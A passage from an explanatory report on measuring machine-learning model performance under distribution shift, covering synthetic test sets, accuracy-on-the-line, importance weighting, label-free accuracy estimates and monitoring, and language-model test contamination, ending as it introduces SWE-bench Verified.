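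A search can also find many errors that come from only a few separate problems. When Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors into clusters, the roughly 120 errors that DSA found on film reviews formed only two or three clusters.

### Tests built around one model

Test examples selected because one model fails on them may not be equally hard for other models. ImageNet-A is a set of real photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. They describe a similar case in language with Swag, a filtered set of common-sense questions. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%, compared with 85% for a human expert.

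Language models can write test questions. In AdaTest, an early system, the language model GPT-3 proposed tests and people refined them. Using a model is cheaper than paying people to write every question, but the model's mistakes can end up in the answer key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, while a related model that repeats 80% of those mistakes and makes no others would score 99%.

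The bias can also go the other way. If developers make the test harder by keeping only the questions that the question-writing model gets wrong, other models in its family will probably do worse than equally good models from other families.

A team can check for this bias by testing several models on both the model-written questions and human-written questions for the same task. Suppose models from the same family as the model that wrote the questions average 88% on the model-written questions and 80% on the human-written ones, while other models average 81% and 79%. The first group scores eight points higher on the model-written questions and the second group scores two points higher, so the advantage from sharing a family is about six points. The team should calculate a margin of error for this difference and repeat the comparison with questions written by a model from another family.

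The same data show whether the two tests agree. If three models score 82%, 78% and 70% on human-written questions and 93%, 91% and 84% on model-written ones, the ranking is the same but the model-written test is much easier. The model-written test could help someone choose between these models, but it would overstate how well they do on human-written questions. Comparing average scores isn't enough to establish agreement, because two tests can have the same average and rank the models differently.

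### Checks before relying on a synthetic test

Before using a score from a synthetic test set, a team should check the labels. Two people can label a random sample of 200 examples without seeing the intended answers. If ten of the intended labels are wrong, the label error rate is about 5%, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. On a yes-or-no task, a 5% label error rate would make a model with 95% accuracy score about 90.5%, if its errors are unrelated to the label errors. The team should audit each severity level, template or group separately, because label errors are often concentrated in a few of them. The audit should also include examples that the model appeared to get right, because correcting labels only where the model appeared to be wrong can raise its score but never lower it.

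Next, a team can test the model on a small real sample from the same conditions. Suppose a model is 85% accurate on thousands of images with artificial fog and 72% accurate on 150 photographs taken in real fog. The 13-point gap is larger than the real score's margin of error, about 7 points, so the artificial fog is probably too easy. If the real score were 81%, the sample would be too small to tell. The real examples must be separate from any that trained the generator, or the comparison will partly test how well the generator copied them. A team can also use the real sample to correct the synthetic score. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* cites a procedure that combines a few human-made examples with many synthetic ones for a better estimate.

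Finally, the team should repeat the test with a different type of generator, because retraining the same type may repeat the same mistakes. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, replacing the preferred generator with two others raised the error for the largest racial group from 0.3 points to 16 and 26 points. The comparison may be unfair to the alternatives, since all three generators used the same training settings. But the generator with the 16-point error did almost as well as the preferred one on a standard measure of distance from real data (0.09 against 0.03, where 0 is a perfect match). If two plausible generators give very different accuracies for the same group, such as 88% and 72%, the team needs more real records from that group.

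## Estimating deployed performance from the test results

By this stage a team may have an in-distribution score, a score from one or two new hospitals and some results on altered images, but none of these is the error rate in use, R_Q(f). The team can try to forecast R_Q(f) from how other models' scores changed under similar shifts. It can also use unlabelled inputs from deployment, which are often plentiful long before labels are.

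### Accuracy on the line

The simplest forecast is that the model with the best in-distribution score will also score best on other distributions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They trained each model on one distribution, then plotted its accuracy on held-out data from that distribution against its accuracy on data from a shifted one.

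They first rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The rescaling helps because a straight line in ordinary percentages would eventually run past 100%. On the new scale, many sets of models lay close to a line

Φ⁻¹(A_T(f)) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(A_P(f))

where A_P(f) is model f's accuracy on the training distribution, A_T(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one, and a and b are the same for every model. The table shows how well the line fits, with an R² of 1 for a perfect fit.

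| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region (FMoW) | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animals at new cameras (iWildCam), pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animals at new cameras (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, training for longer, using more data or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

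Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simplified problem. Two classes each form a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift changes the clouds' spread and the distance between them, and also moves their centres in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the one a linear classifier uses, so the move hardly affects accuracy. The other changes multiply every classifier's probit accuracy by the same factor, b. If the distance between the classes shrinks to 70% of its original value and their spread stays the same, b is 0.7, and a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to about 87%.

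The same theory predicts that models' accuracies may no longer fall on a line if a shift changes the shape of the clouds. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning that its values varied together across pixels in the same way.

The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, is another exception. At the new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The small number of slides may be part of the reason. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, replacing the test set with altered copies of a few images made scores under distribution shift vary more, while doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect.

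### The same ranking at different levels

If b is positive, a model with higher in-distribution accuracy also has higher accuracy after the shift, so the line preserves the ranking. It doesn't fix the accuracy itself, because a and b depend on the shift. Here are two imaginary shifts with b = 1, both with a perfect fit:

| In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy when a = −0.5 | Accuracy when a = −1 |
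|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 44% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 95% | 87% | 74% |

Finding a and b directly requires testing several models on labelled data from the new distribution. This can be worthwhile for a team that expects to replace its model often, since the team can then predict the next model's accuracy on that distribution from its in-distribution score.

The line applies only to models similar to those used to fit it. On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without further training also follow their own line, with a smaller drop in accuracy.

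The line also says little about models with nearly equal in-distribution scores, as D'Amour and colleagues' retrained copies showed.

Effective robustness, which the previous section used to compare training methods, is a model's height above the line. It can't be calculated where there is no line, as on Camelyon17, because there is no baseline to subtract.

Effective robustness is a poor basis for choosing a model to use. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. A user who will face the shifted data should prefer the second model because it is more accurate there, even though its accuracy drops further. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data compared with the same model without the special training.

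Among the 204 ImageNet models tested, only training on larger and more varied data gave effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. Across four datasets collected separately from ImageNet's test set, a model trained on 11,000 image classes gained 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images lost 0.2.

### When better models do worse elsewhere

The value of b need not be positive, because a model that relies more on a spurious feature can do better on an i.i.d. test and worse once deployed.

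Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten copies of an image classifier, trained with different random seeds, and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every original copy, longer retraining went with slightly higher in-distribution accuracy and lower accuracy at a hospital that was not in the training data.

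The models' in-distribution accuracies differed very little, so the researchers also trained 24,000 models with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. The accuracies of these models varied much more, and many showed the same trade-off. Among others, accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the old ones. This suggests that as a model fits the old hospitals more closely, its accuracy at the new one improves up to a point and then falls.

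Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the reversal because of the models those studies compared. When they plotted only the models trained for ten epochs, with all ten copies together, the plot showed a vertical band instead of the downward trends. They also found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five other datasets, this time with ordinary training methods.

In-distribution accuracy could therefore be a bad guide to when the tumour team should stop training. Using a separate validation hospital, as in WILDS, avoids the problem if that hospital's data differ from the training data in much the same way as the data expected in use.

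Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, built a more extreme case from photographs of faces. Hair colour was linked to gender in the training data, and the link changed in the test data. Six models averaged 99.1% in distribution and 28.3% after the shift, and the model with the lowest in-distribution score came second on the shifted data. The six in-distribution scores were within 1.1 points of one another, which makes that change of rank less surprising.

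### Noisy labels

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one way to reverse the slope of the line. Some of the training labels are wrong. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use something peculiar to that example, so it gives small weights to many nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the correct answer. On in-distribution data, the effects of these weights mostly cancel. They add up when a shift moves many of the features in directions that push the model's output the same way.

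Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 nuisance features, and the shift moves each feature by 0.2 against the correct answer. The classifier's output changes by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2, which reverses every prediction that was correct by a margin of less than 2. More training data can make this worse, because it contains more wrong labels to fit.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on satellite images in which they had linked the type of building or land use to the region. They corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted all the noisy labels, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted data. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean, and weaker but still positive when training stopped before the models had fitted every noisy label.

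Few teams would knowingly train on labels that bad, so the experiment doesn't show that reversals are common. But it does suggest auditing the training labels when a model matches 100% of them. If some of the labels are wrong, the team has less reason to trust a ranking by in-distribution accuracy.

### Reversals hidden in an average

A positive trend over a whole test set can also hide a negative one in part of it. Teney and colleagues cite an earlier example, a subset of CIFAR-like images on which better models do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for searching for such subsets.

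The method starts with a table that records which models classify which shifted images correctly. For any subset s of the images, each model i then has an accuracy A_s(fᵢ). OODSelect looks for the subset of a chosen size S that solves

minimise corr(Φ⁻¹(A_P(fᵢ)), Φ⁻¹(A_s(fᵢ))) over s, with |s| = S

The correlation is calculated across models. There are too many subsets to check one by one, so the program gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to S.

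Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to detect whether a patient had any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The models' in-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all the images from the fifth collection, but −0.60 with their accuracy on a selected subset of 55,000 (77%). The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower was a much smaller share of other datasets. For example, it was about 30% of the images in VLCS, a collection of object photographs, and 6% in PACS.

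They used separate models to choose the subset and to measure the final correlation. This partly answers the objection that finding a negative correlation proves little when they searched for images that would produce one. If the selection had depended only on chance errors by the first group of models, the reversal should have disappeared in the second. It remained, though it was weaker when the two groups had different architectures.

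Two control selections give further support. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so choosing difficult images isn't enough to produce the reversal.

Mislabelled images are another possible explanation, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. But when Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that they hadn't trained on the X-rays, accuracy on the selected subset rose with in-distribution accuracy (correlation 0.94). Wrong labels should have lowered the better models' scores there too. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the vision-language models may have seen the public X-ray collections during training.

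The objection is still partly valid, because the final correlation uses new models but the same selected images. It doesn't show that the reversal would recur in new patients of some recognisable kind. In the clinical records, one category of pleural condition, affecting the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a difference too small for a hospital to use to identify the affected patients.

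A negative correlation doesn't show how large the differences in accuracy are either. Suppose model A is right on 600 of 770 selected images and 100 of the other 230, while model B is right on 580 of the selected images and 180 of the others. B is 2.6 points worse on the selected images but six points better overall (76% against 70%). A hospital whose images resemble the full set should choose B. The results on the selected images would matter if a hospital's images were mostly like them, or if mistakes on them did more harm.

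### Importance weighting

A team can avoid relying on trends across models if it has unlabelled inputs from deployment. Importance weighting uses them to adjust the test set, much as the known class proportions did earlier. If P is the distribution of the test data and p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x under P and Q, then

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

An input that is three times as common in use as in the test data counts three times. The formula is valid only if the correct answer depends on the input in the same way in use and in the test data, which is called covariate shift, and every kind of input that occurs in use also occurs in the test data.

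Nobody knows the two densities, but a team can estimate their ratio by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from test inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, the weight is c(x)/(1 − c(x)), where c(x) is the classifier's estimated probability that x came from deployment.

Large weights make the estimate noisy, because a few examples then decide the result. A rough measure of this is the effective sample size:

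n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose half of a camera's pictures in use come from the night, and the team has 1,000 labelled test pictures.

| Night pictures in the test set | Weight of each night picture | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | None to weight | 1,000 |

In the last row, the test set has no night pictures and every daytime picture gets the same weight, so the effective sample size looks perfect even though half of the deployment distribution is missing. The average weight shows the gap, because it estimates the share of deployment that the test data cover. It should be about 1, but here it is 0.5. This check doesn't work if software automatically rescales the weights to average 1.

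For the tumour classifier, a new stain could make every deployed patch look so different from the test patches that the two sets would have almost no overlap. No weighting of the test results could then provide evidence of how well the classifier performs on the deployed patches.

### Estimating unknown class proportions

Under label shift, a team can estimate the new class proportions from the model's predictions, because the inputs within each class look the same as before. If the model has sensitivity s and specificity c, and tumour makes up a share π of deployed patches, the share r that it flags is

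r = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = [r − (1 − c)] / (s + c − 1)

Classifier B misses 4% of tumour patches and raises a false alarm on 8% of clean ones. If it flags 12.4% of unlabelled patches in deployment, the estimated share of tumour patches is (0.124 − 0.08)/(0.96 − 0.08), or 5%. With 10,000 independent patches, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.7 percentage points, assuming the two error rates are exact. The team can then use the 5% to weight its test results. With more than two classes, the same method requires solving a set of linear equations.

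The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the new laboratory's stain raises that rate from 8% to 10%, the same 12.4% flag rate implies that only 2.8% of patches contain tumour. Sometimes the data show that an assumption is wrong. If the classifier flagged 6% of patches, the formula would give a negative share of tumour patches, because clean patches alone should have produced more flags than that.

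The assumptions behind this method and importance weighting usually conflict. Suppose a patch looks equally typical of tumour and healthy tissue. If tumour becomes more common while each class looks the same as before, that patch is now more likely to contain tumour, so the relationship between the input and the correct answer has changed. The team has to use what it knows about the hospitals to decide which kind of shift is more plausible.

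### Confidence and agreement

Other methods use the model's outputs without estimating how the input distribution has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC). The tester sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled in-distribution examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The estimated accuracy in deployment is the share of unlabelled deployment inputs above the same threshold.

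For example, suppose a model is right on 920 of 1,000 validation examples, and 920 of its predictions have a confidence above a threshold of 0.71. If 83% of its predictions in deployment are above that threshold, ATC estimates an accuracy of 83%. The predictions above the threshold don't have to be exactly the correct ones, as long as the totals match. Garg and colleagues report that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods in their experiments. ATC fails when a shift makes the model wrong without making it less confident.

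Measuring agreement between models also requires no labels. Suppose a team trains several models and finds that pairs that agree on 90% of in-distribution examples agree on about 78% of deployment inputs. That is a drop of 0.5 on the probit scale. If other pairs show the same drop, and accuracy follows the same line as agreement, a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy should be about 87% accurate in deployment.

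This method, called agreement on the line, estimates a and b without labels from the new distribution. But it relies on accuracy and agreement following the same line. If all the models use the same shortcut, they can agree on wrong answers.

### Comparing the methods on 29 datasets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the models' true accuracies, and counted the method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

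By that standard, ATC was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Animals at new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
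| Blond men in photographs of faces (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ill women in chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them. On Camelyon17, choosing a model by agreement would have been worse than choosing at random. Another method, which compares predicted class proportions with those in the validation data, had a correlation of 0.80 on Camelyon17 but −0.92 on CelebA. A team therefore can't just pick the method that worked on the most similar-sounding problem.

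Yu and colleagues suggest that the poor results on groups such as blond men come from overconfidence. In the CelebA training data, most people with blond hair are women, so a model may confidently predict that a blond man isn't blond. To check this explanation, they treated each object class in PACS as a group. On these groups, which have no strong spurious feature, five of the methods had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

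These correlations measure only how well a method ranks models. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a perfect correlation. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, in-distribution accuracy already predicts the ranking almost perfectly, so a label-free method adds little there.

### Why unlabelled data can't rule out concept shift

Each method assumes that something stays the same between the test data and deployment:

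| Method | What has to stay the same | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | How the answer depends on the input, with test data covering every kind of input | A new stain that no test slide has |
| Estimating class proportions | How the inputs in each class look to the model | A scanner that raises the false-alarm rate |
| ATC | The match between accuracy and the share of confident predictions | A shortcut that makes the model confidently wrong |
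| Agreement | A shared line for accuracy and agreement | Models that all make the same mistake |

All four methods use only labelled examples from the old distribution, unlabelled inputs from the new one and the models' outputs. If the correct answers to the new inputs changed, this data would stay the same, and so would every estimate.

Suppose a method correctly estimates that a model is 90% accurate under the current definition of a tumour. Pathologists then adopt a new definition that reverses the label on 10% of patches. The model's accuracy falls to 80% if it was right on all of those patches, and rises to 100% if it was wrong on all of them. The unlabelled patches are the same in both cases, so someone has to label them by the new definition to find out which has happened.

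### Labelling a random sample from deployment

The most reliable approach is to draw a random sample of deployment inputs and pay experts to label them. The ordinary binomial interval then applies, whatever kind of shift has occurred. For an expected accuracy p and a margin of error m, the sample size is

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/m²

With an expected accuracy of 90% and a margin of three points, n is about 384. If the team has no idea what accuracy to expect, it can use p = 0.5, which gives 1,067.

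These figures are for independent examples, such as one patch per patient. If the team takes 20 patches from each patient and the correlation between errors on the same patient's patches is 0.3, the design effect of 6.7 raises the requirement to about 2,600 patches from 129 patients. Taking one patch from each of 384 patients requires far fewer labels, but it may cost more if slides are expensive to collect.

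The claim about the tumour classifier's average loss needs more data than a claim about accuracy. If classifier B's measured loss is 0.116, the team needs about 2,900 independent patches for the interval to stay below 0.15. That sample would contain only about six missed tumours, so the interval would be unreliable. Labelling extra patches from patients with confirmed tumours, then weighting them to match their frequency in deployment, would also help.

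The sample has to be random, but labels collected during ordinary work often aren't a random sample. For example, a hospital may examine only the patches that the model flags. With classifier B, the hospital would learn that about 39% of flagged patches contain tumour, but it would never find the tumour patches that the classifier missed.

A labelled sample also tests the label-free estimate. If ATC gives 83% and the sample gives 71% with a margin of four points, the team should stop using ATC for this shift. If the two agree, ATC may be useful between labelled samples, but a later change could still make its estimates inaccurate.

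### Monitoring for failure without labels

Labels can take weeks to arrive, so some teams also want an automatic warning of model failures. A simple monitor raises an alarm whenever the inputs change, but many changes are harmless. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method designed to ignore harmless changes.

It works in three steps:

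1. Train a model whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. The average output is the model's normal prediction.
2. Draw many small batches of held-out in-distribution data. For each batch, sample several alternative sets of predictions from that range, and record the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the normal predictions.
3. In deployment, calculate the same number for each new batch. Raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded values.

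If nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm on about 10% of batches, or about five times a year for a team that checks one batch a week.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, averaged over ten runs.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
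| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The drop from 38% to 25% in the first row is probably noise, because the heart-disease results had standard deviations of 19 to 33 points between runs. An older method, Detectron, did better in several of these tests. For example, it reached 57% on heart disease with 20 inputs. But Detectron needs the original training data during deployment, which privacy rules may forbid, and it has to retrain a model for each check.

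They also tried D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The model's performance hardly changed on patients from 2018 onwards, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added increasing numbers of older patients to the deployment data, performance fell, and both D3M and the other methods detected the drop.

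The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer to each input doesn't change, so it gives no protection against concept shift. An alarm also doesn't show how much accuracy has fallen. Both problems are reasons to keep labelling a small random sample even when the monitor has raised no alarm.

Suppose a team labels 100 independent patches a month for a model that is normally 90% accurate, and investigates if it finds 18 or more errors. While accuracy stays at 90%, the team will investigate unnecessarily in about one month in 100. If accuracy falls to 75%, it has about a 96% chance of noticing in the first month. If accuracy falls only to 85%, that chance is about 24%, so the team should also add up the errors over several months.

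## Choosing test data for language models and agents

The methods so far assume that a team can at least roughly describe the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. The team with the tumour classifier can name the hospitals that both come from, but people can rarely describe either distribution for a large language model.

A language model learns from a large part of the public web, along with books, code and other text, and many developers don't publish a list of their sources. Without that list, an outside tester can't draw a held-out sample from the training distribution P or check whether a test question was in the training data. The tester therefore can't identify any particular test set as in-distribution.

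The deployment distribution is just as hard to define, because the same model may draft a letter, explain a rash and translate a menu. Agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, add another difficulty: their actions change their later inputs. For example, an agent that edits a file badly will then have to work with the bad version.

### Stating the boundaries of use

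Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that an average score can't guarantee that a model will be reliable in open-ended use. Future conversations don't have to follow the probability distribution a tester assumes for them. The next message depends on the user's choices, the model's last reply, the design of the interface and the work the person is doing, and past conversations alone don't show how these factors combine. A tester needs a reason to think the test represents a particular group of users and uses.

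They want regulators to require explicit boundaries covering tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries. For a transit agency's chatbot, the claim might read:

> The chatbot answers at least 95% of questions about fares and timetables correctly. This applies to questions that passengers type in English or Spanish in the agency's app during the first half of 2027, while the chatbot runs the current model version and has access to the live timetable.

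The agency can sample the deployment distribution for this claim, but it has to test again if it switches to a new model version. The drawback is that the claim doesn't cover unplanned uses, which are part of why people value general-purpose assistants. When no distribution can be justified, Mukundan and colleagues suggest testing specific scenarios and making narrower claims.

A claim about a model's reliability should specify the interface and the users because both can change the result. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when researchers tested them alone. Some users left out important information, and some didn't follow good advice. A test made of complete, well-written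 cases would not have revealed either problem.

### Evaluating a model that may have seen the test

Even when the claim is clear, the test questions may have been in the training data. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what an evaluator can still prove in that case. A learner and an evaluator have the same n labelled examples, drawn independently from a distribution Q. The learner builds a model f and can use the examples in any way, including memorising them. The evaluator estimates the model's average loss over Q, R_Q(f), but sees its outputs only on those n examples.

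Let R̂ be the evaluator's estimate. Talwar calls the loss evaluable if there is a method of estimation for which

E_S[sup_f (R̂ − R_Q(f))] ≤ e(n) and E_S[inf_f (R̂ − R_Q(f))] ≥ −e(n)

with an error e(n) that shrinks to zero as n grows. E_S is the average over possible sets of examples. The largest and smallest differences (sup and inf) are taken inside that average, so the learner can choose the worst possible model after seeing the examples.

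His main result is that this is possible only if a limited number of inputs makes up nearly all of the model's use, a distribution he calls amenable. The reasoning is much the same as in Zhao's proof about inputs missing from the training data. Two models can answer every test example correctly even if one is always right on all other inputs and the other is always wrong. The evaluator has to give both the same estimate, so its estimate for at least one of them is off by at least half the share of use that falls outside the test set.

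The share of requests that are new is small if passengers keep asking the same 50 questions, but close to 100% if people ask for comments on their own essays, because hardly any of those requests occurs twice.

When the distribution is amenable, the evaluator can use a simple procedure:

1. Draw two samples of inputs from Q, and run the model on the first.
2. Go through the second sample, which needs labels. If an input also appeared in the first sample, score the model's answer to it.
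3. Count every other input in the second sample as an error.
4. Average the results.

Suppose 50 questions make up 90% of what passengers ask, and the chatbot is right on 95% of those, weighted by how often people ask them. Its overall accuracy is then between 85.5% and 95.5%, depending on whether it gets none or all of the remaining questions right, or something in between.

Memorised answers to common questions do no harm here. Talwar's example is "How much is a monthly pass?", which may appear many times in the training data. Passengers will also ask it every day, so removing it from the test to avoid contamination would make the score less accurate.

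The guarantee requires far more data than a fresh test. If k inputs make up all of the model's use and each has one correct answer, Talwar's bound on the error is 3α, with a failure probability of at most 2δ, for

n = k ln(k/δ)/α + 2[k ln(1 + 1/α) + ln(2/δ)]/α²

For 100 possible inputs and a margin of 15 points at 95% confidence, n is about 264,000 examples. With fresh examples, Hoeffding's bound gives the same margin with 82. The larger sample protects against a learner who makes mistakes on exactly those questions that are rarer in the sample than in use. Few developers would do that on purpose, so a much smaller sample may be enough in practice, but the evaluator would then be relying on an assumption about the developer. Talwar leaves open which such assumptions someone could verify.

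The share of real use covered by the most common inputs depends on what counts as the same input. In 4.2 billion words from the discussion site Reddit, the 1,000 most common words account for nearly three quarters of the total and the 10,000 most common for nearly 93%. Talwar suggests that a moderate number of words could therefore be enough to test a text-to-speech system. He also cites a finding that over 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall within a set of 66 tasks. This is weaker evidence that a moderate-sized test set could be enough, because most prompts fall outside those tasks. Two requests for the same task can also have different correct answers, so a model that has memorised one answer may fail on the other request.

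An evaluator can estimate from the sample how concentrated the distribution is. Talwar gives a version of the procedure whose upper and lower bounds are valid for any distribution, but the bounds are too far apart to be informative if use is widely spread.

### What extra queries can add

The evaluator can do better if they have new unlabelled inputs and can query the model on them. Talwar uses self-correctors, an idea from program testing. Suppose the correct answer to every input x is a fixed number times x. Then the answer to x equals the answer to x + r minus the answer to r, for any r. The evaluator picks r at random, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts, so having memorised the answer to x doesn't help the model.

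The evaluator calculates these corrected answers for the old test inputs and measures how often they differ from the known labels. She then measures how often the model's direct answers differ from the corrected ones on new unlabelled inputs. The sum of these two rates is an upper bound on the model's true error rate, apart from sampling error.

This works only if the correct answers follow a rule with a known structure and there are enough labelled examples to identify the rule. No one has a self-corrector for tasks such as summarising a complaint or planning a holiday. Talwar sees a loose resemblance between this method and shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions, which lowered the scores of language and vision models on several benchmarks. The theory also assumes that Q stays fixed, so it doesn't address distribution shift.

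### Detecting contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes exact copies from reworded ones, and notes that translated copies are especially hard to find by matching text. Methods for detecting contamination differ in the access they need:

| Method | Access needed | Main weakness |
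|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the test items | The training data | Misses rewordings and translations |
| Check whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the words of an item | The model's word probabilities | Common phrases are also easy to predict |
| Ask the model to supply missing details of an item | Ordinary use of the model | A failure to reproduce an item doesn't show that it was absent |
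| Compare scores on old and new items | Ordinary use of the model | The new items may be harder |

If a model reproduces test items verbatim and in detail, that is strong evidence of contamination, but failing to detect contamination is only weak evidence that a test is clean. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that current methods solved only 201 of 335 detection challenges (60%), and that no method could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a developer had used for training. It concludes that disclosure of the training data is a more reliable basis for claims about a benchmark than statistical detection, which can serve as supporting evidence.

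These poor results have several causes. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites work showing that modern models often assign similar probabilities to text they have seen and text they haven't, and that small changes in wording can change whether a text is classified as seen. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, later training on human feedback also removes the usual probability signals.

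*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that detection methods can find only past contamination, and that a benchmark that is clean now may be included in the next copy of the web. Keeping the questions private helps, but a tester who sends them to a company's model also reveals them to the company. Some benchmark makers encrypt their files or add a canary, a unique string that lets developers find and remove the test from their training data. Others write programs that generate new problems for each test.

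### Newly written and later-dated questions

Testers can also write new questions in the style of an old benchmark. An early example is GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K. Talwar cites it as evidence that scores on the old problems don't accurately measure performance on new ones. The two sets of scores are correlated, though, so the old scores may still help to rank models.

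Contamination could also change the ranking if some models benefit from it more than others. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a machine translation study in which contamination could severely inflate scores and larger models were more sensitive to it.

Another option is to use questions that first appeared after a model's training cut-off, such as problems from a recent programming contest. A lower score on the later questions could mean either that the model had seen the earlier ones or that the later ones are harder. An older model helps to separate these explanations, as in this imaginary comparison:

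| Training data ends | Problems from 2025 | Problems from late 2026 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| End of 2024 | 66% | 58% | 8 points |

The older model can't have seen either set, so its eight-point drop suggests that the later problems are harder. The other ten points of the newer model's drop are probably due to contamination. This assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally, which is more plausible if their scores are close. Later-dated tests also need replacing, because the next model's training data may include them.

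### Leaked and faulty items in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty questions can affect the same test. It is a set of 500 programming tasks for AI agents, taken from real bug reports in 12 public software projects. The agent sees the bug report and the code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each candidate task. Developers commonly reported scores on it when they released new models.

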